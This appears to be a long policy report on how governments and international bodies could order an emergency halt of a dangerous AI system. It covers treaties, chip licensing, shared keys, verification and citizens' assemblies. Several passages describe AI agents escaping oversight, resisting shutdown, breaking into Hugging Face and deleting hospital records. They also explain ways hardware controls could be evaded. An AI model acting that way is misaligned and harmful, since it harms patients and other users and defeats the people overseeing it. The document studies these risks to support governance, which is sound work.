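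The WHO's director-general then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". To qualify, the event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated response. The director-general consults the affected country and takes advice from a committee of outside experts, but neither has a veto. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox even though most of the committee's members were against it.

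This process can be quick, depending on what the experts know. China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but was divided over whether the outbreak was an emergency. It met again on 30 January, and Tedros declared an emergency that day.

A declaration requires little of governments. The director-general issues temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless renewed, and countries have no legal duty to follow them. A country that goes further by significantly restricting travel or trade must explain its reasons to the WHO. In January 2020 Tedros advised against such restrictions, but many governments imposed them.

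An AI version of the health rules could let one official, advised by technical experts, declare an emergency even if the developer's home country objects. That official would need early reports, and a 24-hour deadline would be a great improvement on the 29 days or more that OpenAI took to report the Medicare breach. But the health rules require governments to report, and the American government could not have passed on a warning about OpenAI's agents until OpenAI told it. Similar rules for AI would therefore need national laws requiring companies to report incidents quickly.

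The declaration could trigger national powers, though it would not shut down any AI system by itself. For example, a country's shutdown law might let ministers restrict a model for a week after an international declaration. Judges could then examine the declaration as well as the ministers' own opinion. The United States might not want to take part, since it left the WHO in January 2026.

### Do existing rules already provide a plan?

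Jon Truby, who holds a UNESCO chair in AI law at the National University of Singapore, argues that international law already contains some of what the world needs for an AI emergency. The Centre for International Law's *Dr Jon Truby's TIME Op-Ed* summarises the proposal. Truby worries about a superintelligent system that escapes human oversight and resists shutdown, and thinks separate national or corporate responses would be dangerous. His argument relies on three principles.

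Under the duty of due diligence, a state must take reasonable steps to stop people from using its territory to harm other states. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships, because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. A second duty is to prevent transboundary harm. In the best-known case, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that damaged farms in Washington state, and set controls on the smelter. A third duty, under human rights law, is to protect life, which can require governments to deal with foreseeable threats from private companies.

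Under these principles, Canada would have a good legal complaint if the Ohio model were deleting Canadian hospital records. Once American officials knew about the attacks, they would have to take reasonable steps to stop them. They could not excuse inaction by saying that Congress had never passed a shutdown law, because a country cannot use gaps in its own law to justify breaking an international obligation.

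Canada would have trouble enforcing that duty in time. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China doesn't accept it either. The smelter dispute took from the 1920s until 1941 to resolve. These rules help decide who should pay afterwards and may lead a government to prepare, but they don't give anyone authority to order a developer to stop a model today.

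Truby proposes filling that gap with a UN-backed framework that would define the signs of danger, the triggers for a response and the ways to shut a system down. All communication and containment efforts would go through one authorised channel. The existing principles support a duty to cooperate on such a plan, but they don't specify the triggers or who would activate them. Governments would have to agree on both, and a binding shutdown measure would need either a Security Council decision or a new treaty.

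The proposal also covers negotiation with an escaped superintelligence, including the question of who could legitimately speak for humanity. A single channel of communication would also be useful in a more ordinary emergency, such as an agent deleting hospital records. During the June halt, American officials gave Anthropic different reasons for the same order, and several governments dealing with one developer could easily be even less consistent.

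### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN has created two bodies to help governments understand AI and discuss how to govern it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who assess the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with scientists, companies and civil society groups. It held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in 2027.

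The panel could be useful in a crisis because governments might trust its explanation more than one from the company involved or a rival state. It published an account of the Hugging Face break-in just as the General Assembly opened in September, about two months after the event. That delay is reasonable for a scientific assessment but too late to help halt a system. The panel also has no power to inspect a developer's computers, demand activity logs or issue orders.

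The Global Dialogue is even less suited to an emergency, since it meets once a year and makes no binding decisions. But every country can take part, including those with no frontier developers that would still suffer the effects of an attack. That could make it a good place to discuss a reporting system before one is needed.

Chesterman and Hall (2026), two academics who were involved in the UN's earlier AI advisory body, consider both institutions a serious start but want a stronger one. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, they propose an international AI agency that would support common standards for testing and incident reporting. A coalition of willing countries could start it without waiting for a universal treaty. They say it would not license every model, so it would probably improve the information available in an emergency without the authority to stop a system.

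### What happened to emergency platforms

In 2021, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed a more direct response to global crises. An "emergency platform" would bring together governments, UN agencies, companies and experts after a shock that affected many countries and that no single institution could handle. It would be temporary, and its members would change with each crisis. In a 2023 policy paper, Guterres included a major disruption of cyberspace among the possible shocks and asked governments to give the secretary-general standing authority to convene a platform automatically.

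In an AI emergency, a secretary-general could have used the platform to put OpenAI, Hugging Face, the American government and technical experts on the same call without first asking the Security Council to agree on a meeting. The platform would have coordinated their work and sought commitments from them, but it could not have ordered a halt.

Some governments worried that the secretary-general would gain too much power or bypass existing UN bodies. The Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, kept the idea of emergency platforms but did not give the secretary-general standing authority to convene them. It asked the secretary-general to draft procedures for convening them and to present these to governments for consideration.

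Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the secretary-general bring any threat to international peace and security to the Security Council's attention. António Guterres, who leaves office on 31 December 2026, used this power in December 2023 over the war in Gaza. Two days later, the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire.

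## What would a treaty body with power to order a halt look like?

A new treaty could create an international body with its own inspectors and the power to stop AI development in every member country. The treaty would achieve little without the United States and China, and the American government opposes new global rules on AI. Several groups of researchers have drafted plans anyway, so that leaders would have a starting point for negotiations if they changed their minds.

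Most of these plans set a standing limit on how powerful AI may become. A body designed to enforce such a limit may lack the power to order an emergency halt of a particular system after an incident.

### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full treaty of 15 articles. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and would prevent anyone from building it until researchers knew how to do so safely, which might take decades.

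The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that would decide by consensus. The Council would appoint a director-general to run a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips and approve training runs. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries would join partly to gain access to AI chips, which outsiders generally could not buy. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, could accept the rules without signing, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

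The limits on training depend on the number of arithmetic operations used. The limit on chips uses Nvidia's H100 as its unit.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | More than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training below those bans | More than 10^22 operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it |
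| Small-scale training | Less than 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping AI chips together or networked | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

The ban on new models would start at a hundredth of the training computation at which Biden's 2023 order required companies to file reports. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in 2025, took about three times as many operations to train as the treaty would allow. Existing models, including chatbots, could keep running.

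Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. They could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared set of chips just under the limit could therefore train a small model but would struggle to train a banned one.

That protection would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, and 16 H100s could train it in nine days. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or reduce the computing needed to train it. It exempts work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis.

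#### Joining in stages

Scher and colleagues describe one hypothetical path to the treaty. The American and Chinese leaders would first make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems each year, and warn each other before large training runs. In the third stage, they would negotiate the limits and test ways to check compliance. The treaty would take effect only in the fourth stage, and members would then have 120 days to move all their larger groups of chips into declared facilities.

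The "notification mechanism" that the two governments discussed in September 2026 would fit into the second stage. It would be useful even if they went no further.

#### Responding to violations

A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation, which would be due within five days. The Executive Council could also order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.

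As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing data centres. That country would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. Other members would agree not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

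The consensus rule would let the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory, or a finding that it had broken the treaty. The other country could then respond only with its own sanctions, sabotage or force, none of which needs the Council's approval. This is a serious problem because the most powerful members could veto the milder collective remedies but not a military strike.

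### The pause button

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would work mainly through the chips themselves. A training run that would exceed an agreed amount of computing would trigger it, even if nothing had gone wrong. They prefer a computing limit to testing models for dangerous abilities, because tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for.

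The proposal doesn't settle on a computing threshold, but mentions 10^25 operations as a ceiling that appears in other proposals. An expert panel would revise the threshold regularly and could lower it if a new model matched an older one's performance with less computing.

In one version, each chip would be licensed to perform a certain number of operations, and would stop or slow down severely once it had used them up. A national regulator or treaty body would issue the licences and could refuse to renew them. Governments would also control chip exports and production, and cloud companies would check the identities of customers who wanted a lot of computing power. An international body would keep a register of chips and send inspectors to the factories that made them.

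Refusing to renew licences could stop chips already in use from running models as well as training them. But a chip with a month's worth of operations left could carry on for a month. Shorter licences would make a halt faster, but a mistake or outage at the licensing office would then cause more disruption. Refusing a chip's licence also can't stop a rogue agent without stopping a hospital's scan-reading software running on the same machine.

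### Sharing the keys

Several governments could control the licences together. Each would hold a secret digital key, and the chips would need signatures made with those keys to keep working. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares this kind of control to "distributing a veto".

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes suitable hardware, which nobody has yet produced for sale. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. The power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

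When governments share the keys, the number needed to stop a chip depends on how many signatures the chip needs to keep running. If n governments hold keys and a chip needs k signatures, it stops when n − k + 1 governments refuse to sign. With five governments, any one can stop a chip that needs all five signatures. If the chip needs three signatures, three governments must refuse, and if it needs only one, all five must refuse.

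Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss both extremes. In what they call the simplest system of mutual vetoes, each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing. They don't expect governments to do this regularly, but the threat would help countries that had fallen behind negotiate a slowdown or a share of the technology. Elsewhere they suggest accepting a signature from any one of several major states, so that disabling someone's chips would effectively require consensus.

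Giving every government a veto would allow the fastest halt but also invite the most abuse. China could switch off American data centres during a dispute over Taiwan, or the United States could do the same to China. Aarne and Petrie suggest guaranteeing some computing whatever happens, such as small groups of chips and models the authorities have confirmed to be safe. This could keep a hospital's software running. But if the approval were irrevocable, as they suggest it might be, it would also protect a model that later turned out to be dangerous.

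A state might also secretly find a way around the locks, then refuse to sign the update that would fix the flaw, leaving everyone else restricted while it raced ahead. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make binding rules built into chips unacceptable to important states. They expect an agreement that only checks compliance to be more stable, because a state that caught another cheating could immediately respond in kind.

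### What inspectors and devices could check

All of these plans depend on verification, which is how states check that others are obeying an agreement. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that inspectors could do a lot immediately if governments let them in, but most technical methods needed years of research.

#### Finding the chips

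New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count the chips at the factory and follow them to a declared data centre.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Governments could require owners to report them and could compare the reports with sales records, but smuggled chips would be missing from both. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025.

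A chip could also help prove its location. Servers in known places would send it messages and time its replies, since a chip in another country would take longer to answer. The chip would use a secret key to show that the replies came from it. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so this method needs better security than current chips offer.

#### Finding the data centres

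Scher and colleagues say that sites with 100,000 H100 chips are easy to find from their size, heat and demand for electricity, and that intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts before cooling, while 100 need only about 70 kilowatts.

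The treaty's limit of 16 chips is far below what a satellite could detect. Enforcing it would depend on local police and on insiders willing to talk, which is why the treaty offers whistleblowers and their families asylum. This approach could work well against a company but would be less reliable against a government hiding its own project at a military base.

#### Checking what the computers are doing

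Inspectors at a declared data centre could examine the training code and data before a run began. They could also repeat part of the computation on another machine and check whether the results matched the owner's records. Both sides would have to trust that machine not to leak company or military secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

A simpler method is to limit the speed of the cables between chips. Chips must exchange far more data to train a large model than to answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The group could run a chatbot but would contribute little to a large training run. However, Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which training achieved similar results with about a hundredth of the usual connection speed. As such methods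 improve, slow cables will be less of an obstacle.

Devices in or around the chips could reduce the need for inspectors. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that licences could be ready within a year if they relied on updates to the chips' built-in software, but rate their resistance to tampering as low. They expect secure cases with a supervising processor to take several years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which also proposes periodic licences for chips, concedes that software controls are not meant to be perfectly secure. They might stop a smuggler but probably not a major government.

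#### What could escape detection

A government could split a banned training run among many small sites that each looked harmless, and a few researchers could develop a better training method on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing AI researchers and tracking where they work. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so monitoring the best-known researchers is possible, but this approach would miss newcomers.

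Checking how an existing model is used is even harder. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to tell whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. A data centre running a coding assistant may look the same from outside as one running an agent that hacks hospitals.

### Stopping a system after an incident

The MIRI treaty gives its technical body three powers that resemble an emergency halt. If inspectors see worrying behaviour during an approved training run, the body can pause that run and others like it. If delay would be dangerous, the director-general can immediately tighten the limits on training, chips and research for 30 days, after which the change needs the Executive Council's approval. If the body can't verify that chips aren't being used for something the treaty prohibits, their owner must switch them off.

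None of these powers clearly covers the Ohio company from the earlier example, whose model is deleting hospital records. The model already exists, and the treaty restricts making models far more than using them. The director-general might order the chips switched off on the grounds that nobody can verify anything at a data centre whose owner refuses to cooperate, but the American government could veto the order.

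Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments must control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests of a model, so a power limited to training runs would not have stopped them.

A body meant for emergencies would need reports from companies within hours. It would need the power to stop a model from running, secure its weights and suspend related training. Its orders should also apply to data centres and cloud companies, since the developer may not control every copy of the model. One official or a small panel would need authority to act for a few days without the consent of the developer's home country, because an attack could be over before Washington and Beijing agreed on a response.

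Governments are unlikely to give an outside body that much power over every data centre. They might accept a narrower power that applied only to an AI system that its developer had reported as out of control, or to one that was attacking computers in several countries.

A standing agreement would still make an emergency halt easier. Officials could use the register of chips to see where a large system could be running, and inspectors already at the site could confirm that the machines were off. Without those preparations, an international body would have to search for the hardware, as Colgan and colleagues describe within the United States, but in dozens of countries at once.

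### How a halt would end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how countries would decide to relax a limit on training. Finke reviewed agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none was set to end once countries reached a specified goal. The agreements mostly set out what happens when a country wants to leave early.

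Every rule for ending a halt gives someone a reason to manipulate it. The table draws on Finke's analysis, including its ratings of how accurately each rule would reflect the real danger.

| The limit ends when... | What the rule encourages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All members agree, with no other way out | A country that changes its mind may simply break the treaty | Medium |
| A fixed date arrives | Developers prepare to race on that date, and lobby governments before the vote on renewal | Low |
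| A member withdraws because of extraordinary events | Countries argue about whether the events justify leaving, as they did over North Korea and the nuclear treaty | Low |
| Safety research and other preparations have progressed enough | Companies aim to pass the test, whether or not the danger has fallen | High |
| Serious AI incidents stop | Someone who wants to keep the limit could cause an incident | Medium |
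| Countries create a joint AI project | A country whose membership is essential can keep the limit in place by staying out | Medium |

The rule about incidents would also give a company that wanted the limit lifted a reason to hide its accidents.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, misuse and harm to society. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. If extraordinary events occurred, a country could withdraw earlier with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, so members could respond before an outsider caught up.

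The MIRI treaty has no end date, and a country would have to give 12 months' notice to leave. It would also have to hand over or disable its larger groups of chips, and other countries could still attack its data centres if it tried to build superintelligence. A government determined enough to leave would probably refuse to give up its chips, so this rule is mainly a warning of what might follow.

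Both plans are far too slow for an emergency halt. An order to stop one system should expire within days, as a domestic one should, unless members vote to extend it. Shared keys would make expiry difficult if every government had a veto, because the chips would stay off until all the governments signed again. Any one of them could demand something in return for signing.

### Would the great powers agree?

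Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign their treaty, but argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction would be intolerable. Their argument does not explain what would alarm leaders enough to sign. The summer's incidents did not end American opposition to global rules.

Aarne and Petrie have a better answer to the related objection that countries would sign and then cheat. In a simplified version of their argument, the present balance of power is worth 1, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If breaking the agreement first gave a country a 75% chance of winning, racing would be worth 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13, before accounting for the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe risk of about 11% would reduce that to 1, and any higher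 risk would make it better to stay in the agreement. They calculate a threshold of around 10%. But the result depends on what leaders believe. A president who thought the risk was 1%, or that victory was worth ten times as much as the status quo, would still race.

#### Secret projects

A secret project on the scale of today's frontier training would probably leave many traces, including chip purchases, heavy electricity use and hundreds of employees who might talk. As training gets cheaper, secret projects would become harder to detect. The treaty addresses this by banning research, but a research ban is one of the hardest rules to verify. The treaty might therefore work well for a few years and then become steadily less reliable.

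#### Lost benefits

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up useful AI, but they point out that existing models could keep running and that the technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. Those exceptions would not replace the discoveries that better general-purpose models might lead to, so the loss could be very large if the halt lasted decades. Whether the treaty is worth that loss depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. A two-week halt of one model gives up far less, so a much lower level of risk would justify it.

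Signing a treaty in 2027 rather than 2025 would let people keep better models, but those models would also be more dangerous if misused.

#### Concentrated power

A body that tracks chips and researchers could help governments spy on or silence their critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a private company might build a superintelligence controlled by as few as one to ten people. They also suggest safeguards such as transparency and a narrow definition of the body's authority.

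The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close and someone can control it, but it doesn't justify how the proposed treaty distributes power among governments. The United States and China could amend the treaty for every member by agreeing between themselves. Other countries could make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years, but would have no vote.

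## Could a body representing the world's people decide on a halt?

No body that represents the world's people has the power to halt an AI system. Campaigners have proposed a global citizens' assembly, with members chosen by lot, and a parliament attached to the United Nations. Both might one day play a part, though they would begin by giving advice. Their most realistic role would be to decide in advance when a halt is acceptable and to review any halt afterwards.

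### Why people want a wider say

An escaped AI agent could attack hospitals in any country, but a few companies decide what to build and a few governments would decide when to stop them. Patel and Wilson (2025) argue in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that a handful of companies and state-backed laboratories hold power over AI and operate globally, while most regulation is national and responds only after harm occurs.

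In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act on AI. The political theorist Hélène Landemore objects that the call leaves everyone else out. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she says more people need a say "before consequential decisions are made", whether the danger is humans losing control of AI or countries losing control of their own affairs.

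The same argument applies to the costs of a halt. In June, one letter from the American commerce secretary cut off Anthropic's users worldwide. A programmer in Kenya who relied on Fable had no vote in electing the president who appointed the secretary.

### An assembly chosen by lot

Members of a citizens' assembly hear evidence, discuss it and agree on recommendations. Ireland held such assemblies before its referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion. An article in Fortune (2023) proposed a global assembly on AI, which would seek consensus on the technology's limits and draft a universal bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would then work out specific policies.

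*Global Citizens' Assemblies* (Bummel, Curato and colleagues, 2025) explains how the UN could set up such an assembly. Article 22 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly create whatever subsidiary bodies it needs, and it has probably created more than 500. A group of countries would propose a resolution, which would need a majority vote. Countries would not have to ratify a treaty.

The UN could then run one permanent assembly that moved from topic to topic, or a permanent office that organised a separate assembly whenever a UN body asked for one. Bummel and colleagues prefer the second option because it is more flexible. The body that asked for advice would have to reply on time and explain why it had accepted or rejected each recommendation.

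They do not want these assemblies to make law or oversee governments. The members would have no mandate from voters, and nobody could vote them out. The General Assembly also could not give a subsidiary body the power to order a halt, because it does not have that power itself.

A small assembly is also a rough sample of humanity. If 100 people were drawn at random from the world's population, a country with 1% of that population, such as Germany, would have a 37% chance of getting no members. Bummel and colleagues cite an estimate that a proper sample would need more than 5,000 people, which they consider too many for a real discussion. Organisers can correct some of the imbalance by favouring under-represented groups. But according to Democracy Without Borders' *Global Citizens’ Assemblies should help revive the UN*, Farsan Ghassim of the University of Oxford objected at the proposal's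 launch that somebody must then decide which groups to favour.

Members from authoritarian countries might also fear punishment for their votes. A farmer in China could hesitate to support halting a Chinese company's model. Bummel and colleagues suggest secret ballots, closed sessions and anonymity, or recruiting members from a country's diaspora, though these measures would only reduce the risk.

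### A parliament at the UN

Members of a UN parliamentary assembly would be sitting members of national parliaments or people elected directly. Democracy Without Borders, which coordinates the campaign for the assembly, wants it to start as a largely consultative body, gain powers as it becomes more democratic, and eventually turn into a world parliament. More than 1,600 current and former members of parliament support the campaign.

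These members would serve longer than people chosen by lot and could build up expertise on AI. Most would belong to political parties, and in democracies voters could remove them. Bummel and colleagues therefore think oversight powers belong with a parliamentary assembly. It would be the more natural body to confirm or end a halt, if governments ever gave it that power.

Countries would first have to agree on how to divide the body's seats. If seats were strictly proportional to population, India and China would hold about a third of them, while an equal number for every country would give Tuvalu as many as India. The Global Governance Forum has published a draft formula for allocating seats, according to the Campaign for UN Parliamentary Assembly's *Civil society declaration on SDG16 backs a UN parliamentary body*. Some national parliaments also lack competitive elections, so their delegates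 might vote as their governments wished.

The idea has supporters, but governments have not committed to it. The 2026 declaration asks governments only to consider a parliamentary body. The European Parliament, the most advanced example of an international parliament, began in 1952 with delegates from national parliaments and did not hold direct elections until 1979. A UN version is unlikely to be ready for the next AI emergency.

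### The Global Assembly of 2021

Civil society groups have already tried a global citizens' assembly on climate change. The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis brought together 100 people in 2021, around the time of the COP26 summit in Glasgow.

On 24 June the organisers held a lottery that used NASA's population data to draw 100 points on the globe, according to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*. A community organisation near each point then found four to six candidates, partly by knocking on doors and approaching people in the street. A second lottery chose one candidate from each place, so that the group would resemble the world in age, gender, education and views on climate change.

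In their evaluation of the project, *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) found that strict random selection was impossible in some places and that the local organisations often knew the people they put forward.

The members met online for 68 hours between 7 October and 18 December, according to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*. Interpreters helped them take part in their own languages. Some members could not read. The project cost about $1 million, very little by the standards of international diplomacy.

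Members of the assembly presented a draft declaration at COP26 on 1 November. António Guterres had endorsed the project, but Curato and colleagues found "little evidence" that it influenced global climate policy. No public authority had commissioned the assembly or promised to respond to it. The assembly was also asked how humanity could address the crisis fairly and effectively, a question so broad that members produced general principles instead of proposals negotiators could adopt.

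This verdict is credible, partly because Curato, who had chaired a committee that advised the organisers, had little reason to be harsh. Two of the organisers, Mellier and Wilson (2023), agree in *A Global Citizens’ Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* that it is fair to assume the impact on institutions was limited. Of the members who answered a survey, 97% called the experience very or quite valuable.

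A second global assembly met in early 2026. Patel and Wilson had expected a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly to start discussing AI around then, but this one discussed food and climate. Its 105 members held 14 three-hour sessions between 17 January and 14 March, according to *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026). They agreed on 22 recommendations, each with at least 85% support, according to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026), written by one of the organisers. It is still unclear whether governments will act on the recommendations.

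The current campaign for AI is more modest. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, by Davies and several co-authors, proposes that the UN's Global Dialogue and the AI summits set aside formal opportunities for officials to consider the conclusions of citizens' assemblies. They published the proposal on 6 July 2026, as the Dialogue opened, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). It would give citizens a regular hearing but no power to stop a model.

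### Why an assembly could not run an emergency

The 2021 assembly held its first session 105 days after the lottery of places and took another 25 days to produce a draft declaration. Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days in June 2026, so an assembly that started recruiting when Lutnick sent his letter would still have been looking for members when he withdrew it.

A permanent assembly would already have its members, but gathering them at short notice would still be difficult. Some members of the 2021 assembly had poor internet connections or power cuts, and one in a conflict zone in Central Africa could not travel in the evening because of a curfew. An AI attack that disrupted the internet could also prevent an online assembly from meeting.

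Members would also struggle to judge the technical evidence. Xiyue (2026) says in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that diagnosing an incident takes speed and specialised knowledge, and that sharing the details with an assembly could be dangerous. For example, if an agent had exploited an unrepaired flaw in hospital software, officials would not want to describe that flaw to 100 people around the world.

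Xiyue thinks assemblies are much better at deciding how much risk a society should accept, and at judging later whether officials acted legitimately. This seems right. A sample of the world's population has no special advantage in answering a factual question, such as whether an agent is inside a hospital's computers. But whether to cut off millions of users because of a 5% chance of disaster is partly a question of values, on which ordinary people's views matter as much as an engineer's.

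Landemore has a plan for consulting people when time is short. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should and should never do, and draft a set of principles within months. People would then discuss the draft online, and if time allowed, national and local assemblies would feed into a global one. The principles would carry moral weight, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but no court could enforce them.

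Even the first stage would be too slow for an emergency, though it could help governments write rules beforehand. It would also create a conflict of interest, because OpenAI would be using ChatGPT to ask people when a government should be able to switch ChatGPT off. Landemore recognises that a few companies would control the process, and wants people to check and correct the draft in the later stages.

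### Approving the rules in advance

Xiyue proposes that an assembly help set the limits of emergency action in advance. Officials would then act quickly within those limits, and an assembly could later review what they did. The illustrative version below goes further by adding a small international committee and a binding vote to confirm or end the halt.

1. An assembly spends several months hearing evidence and approves a list of triggers and limits. One trigger might be an agent that is attacking computers in at least three countries and that its developer cannot stop. The limits might allow the committee to halt only the system involved, for no more than ten days.
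2. When an emergency occurs, a committee of perhaps seven people examines the evidence. If a trigger has been met, it can order a halt within hours, and must publish its reasons as soon as it is safe to do so.
3. The assembly meets within the ten days to confirm the halt, narrow it or end it.

In the earlier example of an agent on rented computers in 40 countries, the assembly would already have decided whether a halt was ever acceptable, so the committee would only have to establish where the agent was and whether its developer had lost control. The assembly's vote would also be far simpler than writing a climate declaration, so members who were already trained could probably manage it in a few sessions.

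If the halt lapsed automatically when the assembly missed its deadline to vote, someone who wanted the agent to keep running could try to disrupt the vote. If the halt continued automatically, the committee would have a reason to delay the vote. A reasonable compromise would be to allow one short extension when the assembly could not meet, after which the halt would expire automatically.

As with a domestic shutdown law, the list of triggers might miss a new kind of danger. The assembly could review the list every year and let the committee act on unlisted dangers, but only for two or three days.

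Governments would object most, since a binding vote by people chosen at random would go further than even Bummel and colleagues recommend. Governments might accept an advisory vote, with a duty to explain publicly if they kept a model offline against the assembly's advice. Either way, the committee's orders would work only where governments had agreed to enforce them.

### How voting rules trade one mistake for another

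A committee or council can err by rejecting a justified halt or by approving an unjustified one. A simplified example shows how the voting rule affects each kind of error.

Suppose a council of 15 members needs nine votes to order a halt, the same number the Security Council needs to adopt a resolution. Nobody abstains, and members vote independently. Each member has a 0.8 probability of voting for a halt if it is justified and a 0.4 probability if it isn't.

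Without vetoes, the council would approve a justified halt about 98% of the time. If five members had vetoes, all five would have to vote yes, which has a probability of 0.8^5, or about 33%. At least four of the other ten members would also have to agree, but that is almost certain. For an unjustified halt, the probability that all five agree is 0.4^5, or about 1%, and the need for four more votes reduces this to 0.6%.

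| Voting rule | Chance of approving a justified halt | Chance of approving an unjustified halt |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of 15 votes, no vetoes | 98% | 9.5% |
| Nine of 15 votes, five members with vetoes | 33% | 0.6% |
| Twelve of 15 votes, no vetoes | 65% | 0.2% |

Vetoes prevent nearly all unjustified halts but also block two-thirds of the justified ones. Whether vetoes are worthwhile depends partly on how often people request halts without good reason. If ten of every 100 requests were justified, the council without vetoes would approve about ten justified halts and nine unjustified ones. With vetoes, it would approve about three justified halts and, on average, fewer than one unjustified halt.

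It also depends on how much harm each mistake does. A week without a chatbot is usually less harmful than a week of attacks on hospitals, which favours making a short halt easy to approve and a long one harder. The last row of the table shows that, in this example, requiring 12 votes is better on both counts than giving five members vetoes, so a council could start a halt with nine votes and require 12 to extend it.

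Real votes are not independent, and a government may protect its own companies. If one of the five members with a veto had only a 20% chance of supporting a justified halt because the developer was based in its country, the council's chance of approving that halt would fall from 33% to about 8%. Allies also tend to vote together, so five vetoes may have the effect of only two or three independent ones.

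Members may also make the same mistake because they all rely on the same information. In the extreme case, where all 15 follow one technical briefing, they would all vote the same way. The council would then approve 80% of justified halts and 40% of unjustified ones, with or without vetoes.

This is a particular problem for a citizens' assembly. If 100 members voted independently with the same probabilities as before, a simple majority would approve almost every justified halt and only about 1.7% of unjustified ones, which looks much better than the council's results. But in 2021 Curato and colleagues found that members tended to treat facilitators as teachers and the experts' recorded talks as the most important source of knowledge. They had little opportunity to question the experts. An assembly reviewing a halt would need to hear from specialists who disagreed, including some from the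 developer, and be able to question them live.

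## Why prepare before the emergency, and what should a plan contain?

A government can prepare for an AI emergency by writing a response plan that officials would use in the first hours to decide whether to halt a system. It can also draft laws and treaties for the months afterwards, when leaders may accept rules they had previously refused. Preparing these in advance helps because people in a crisis have little time to invent anything, so they tend to use whatever already exists.

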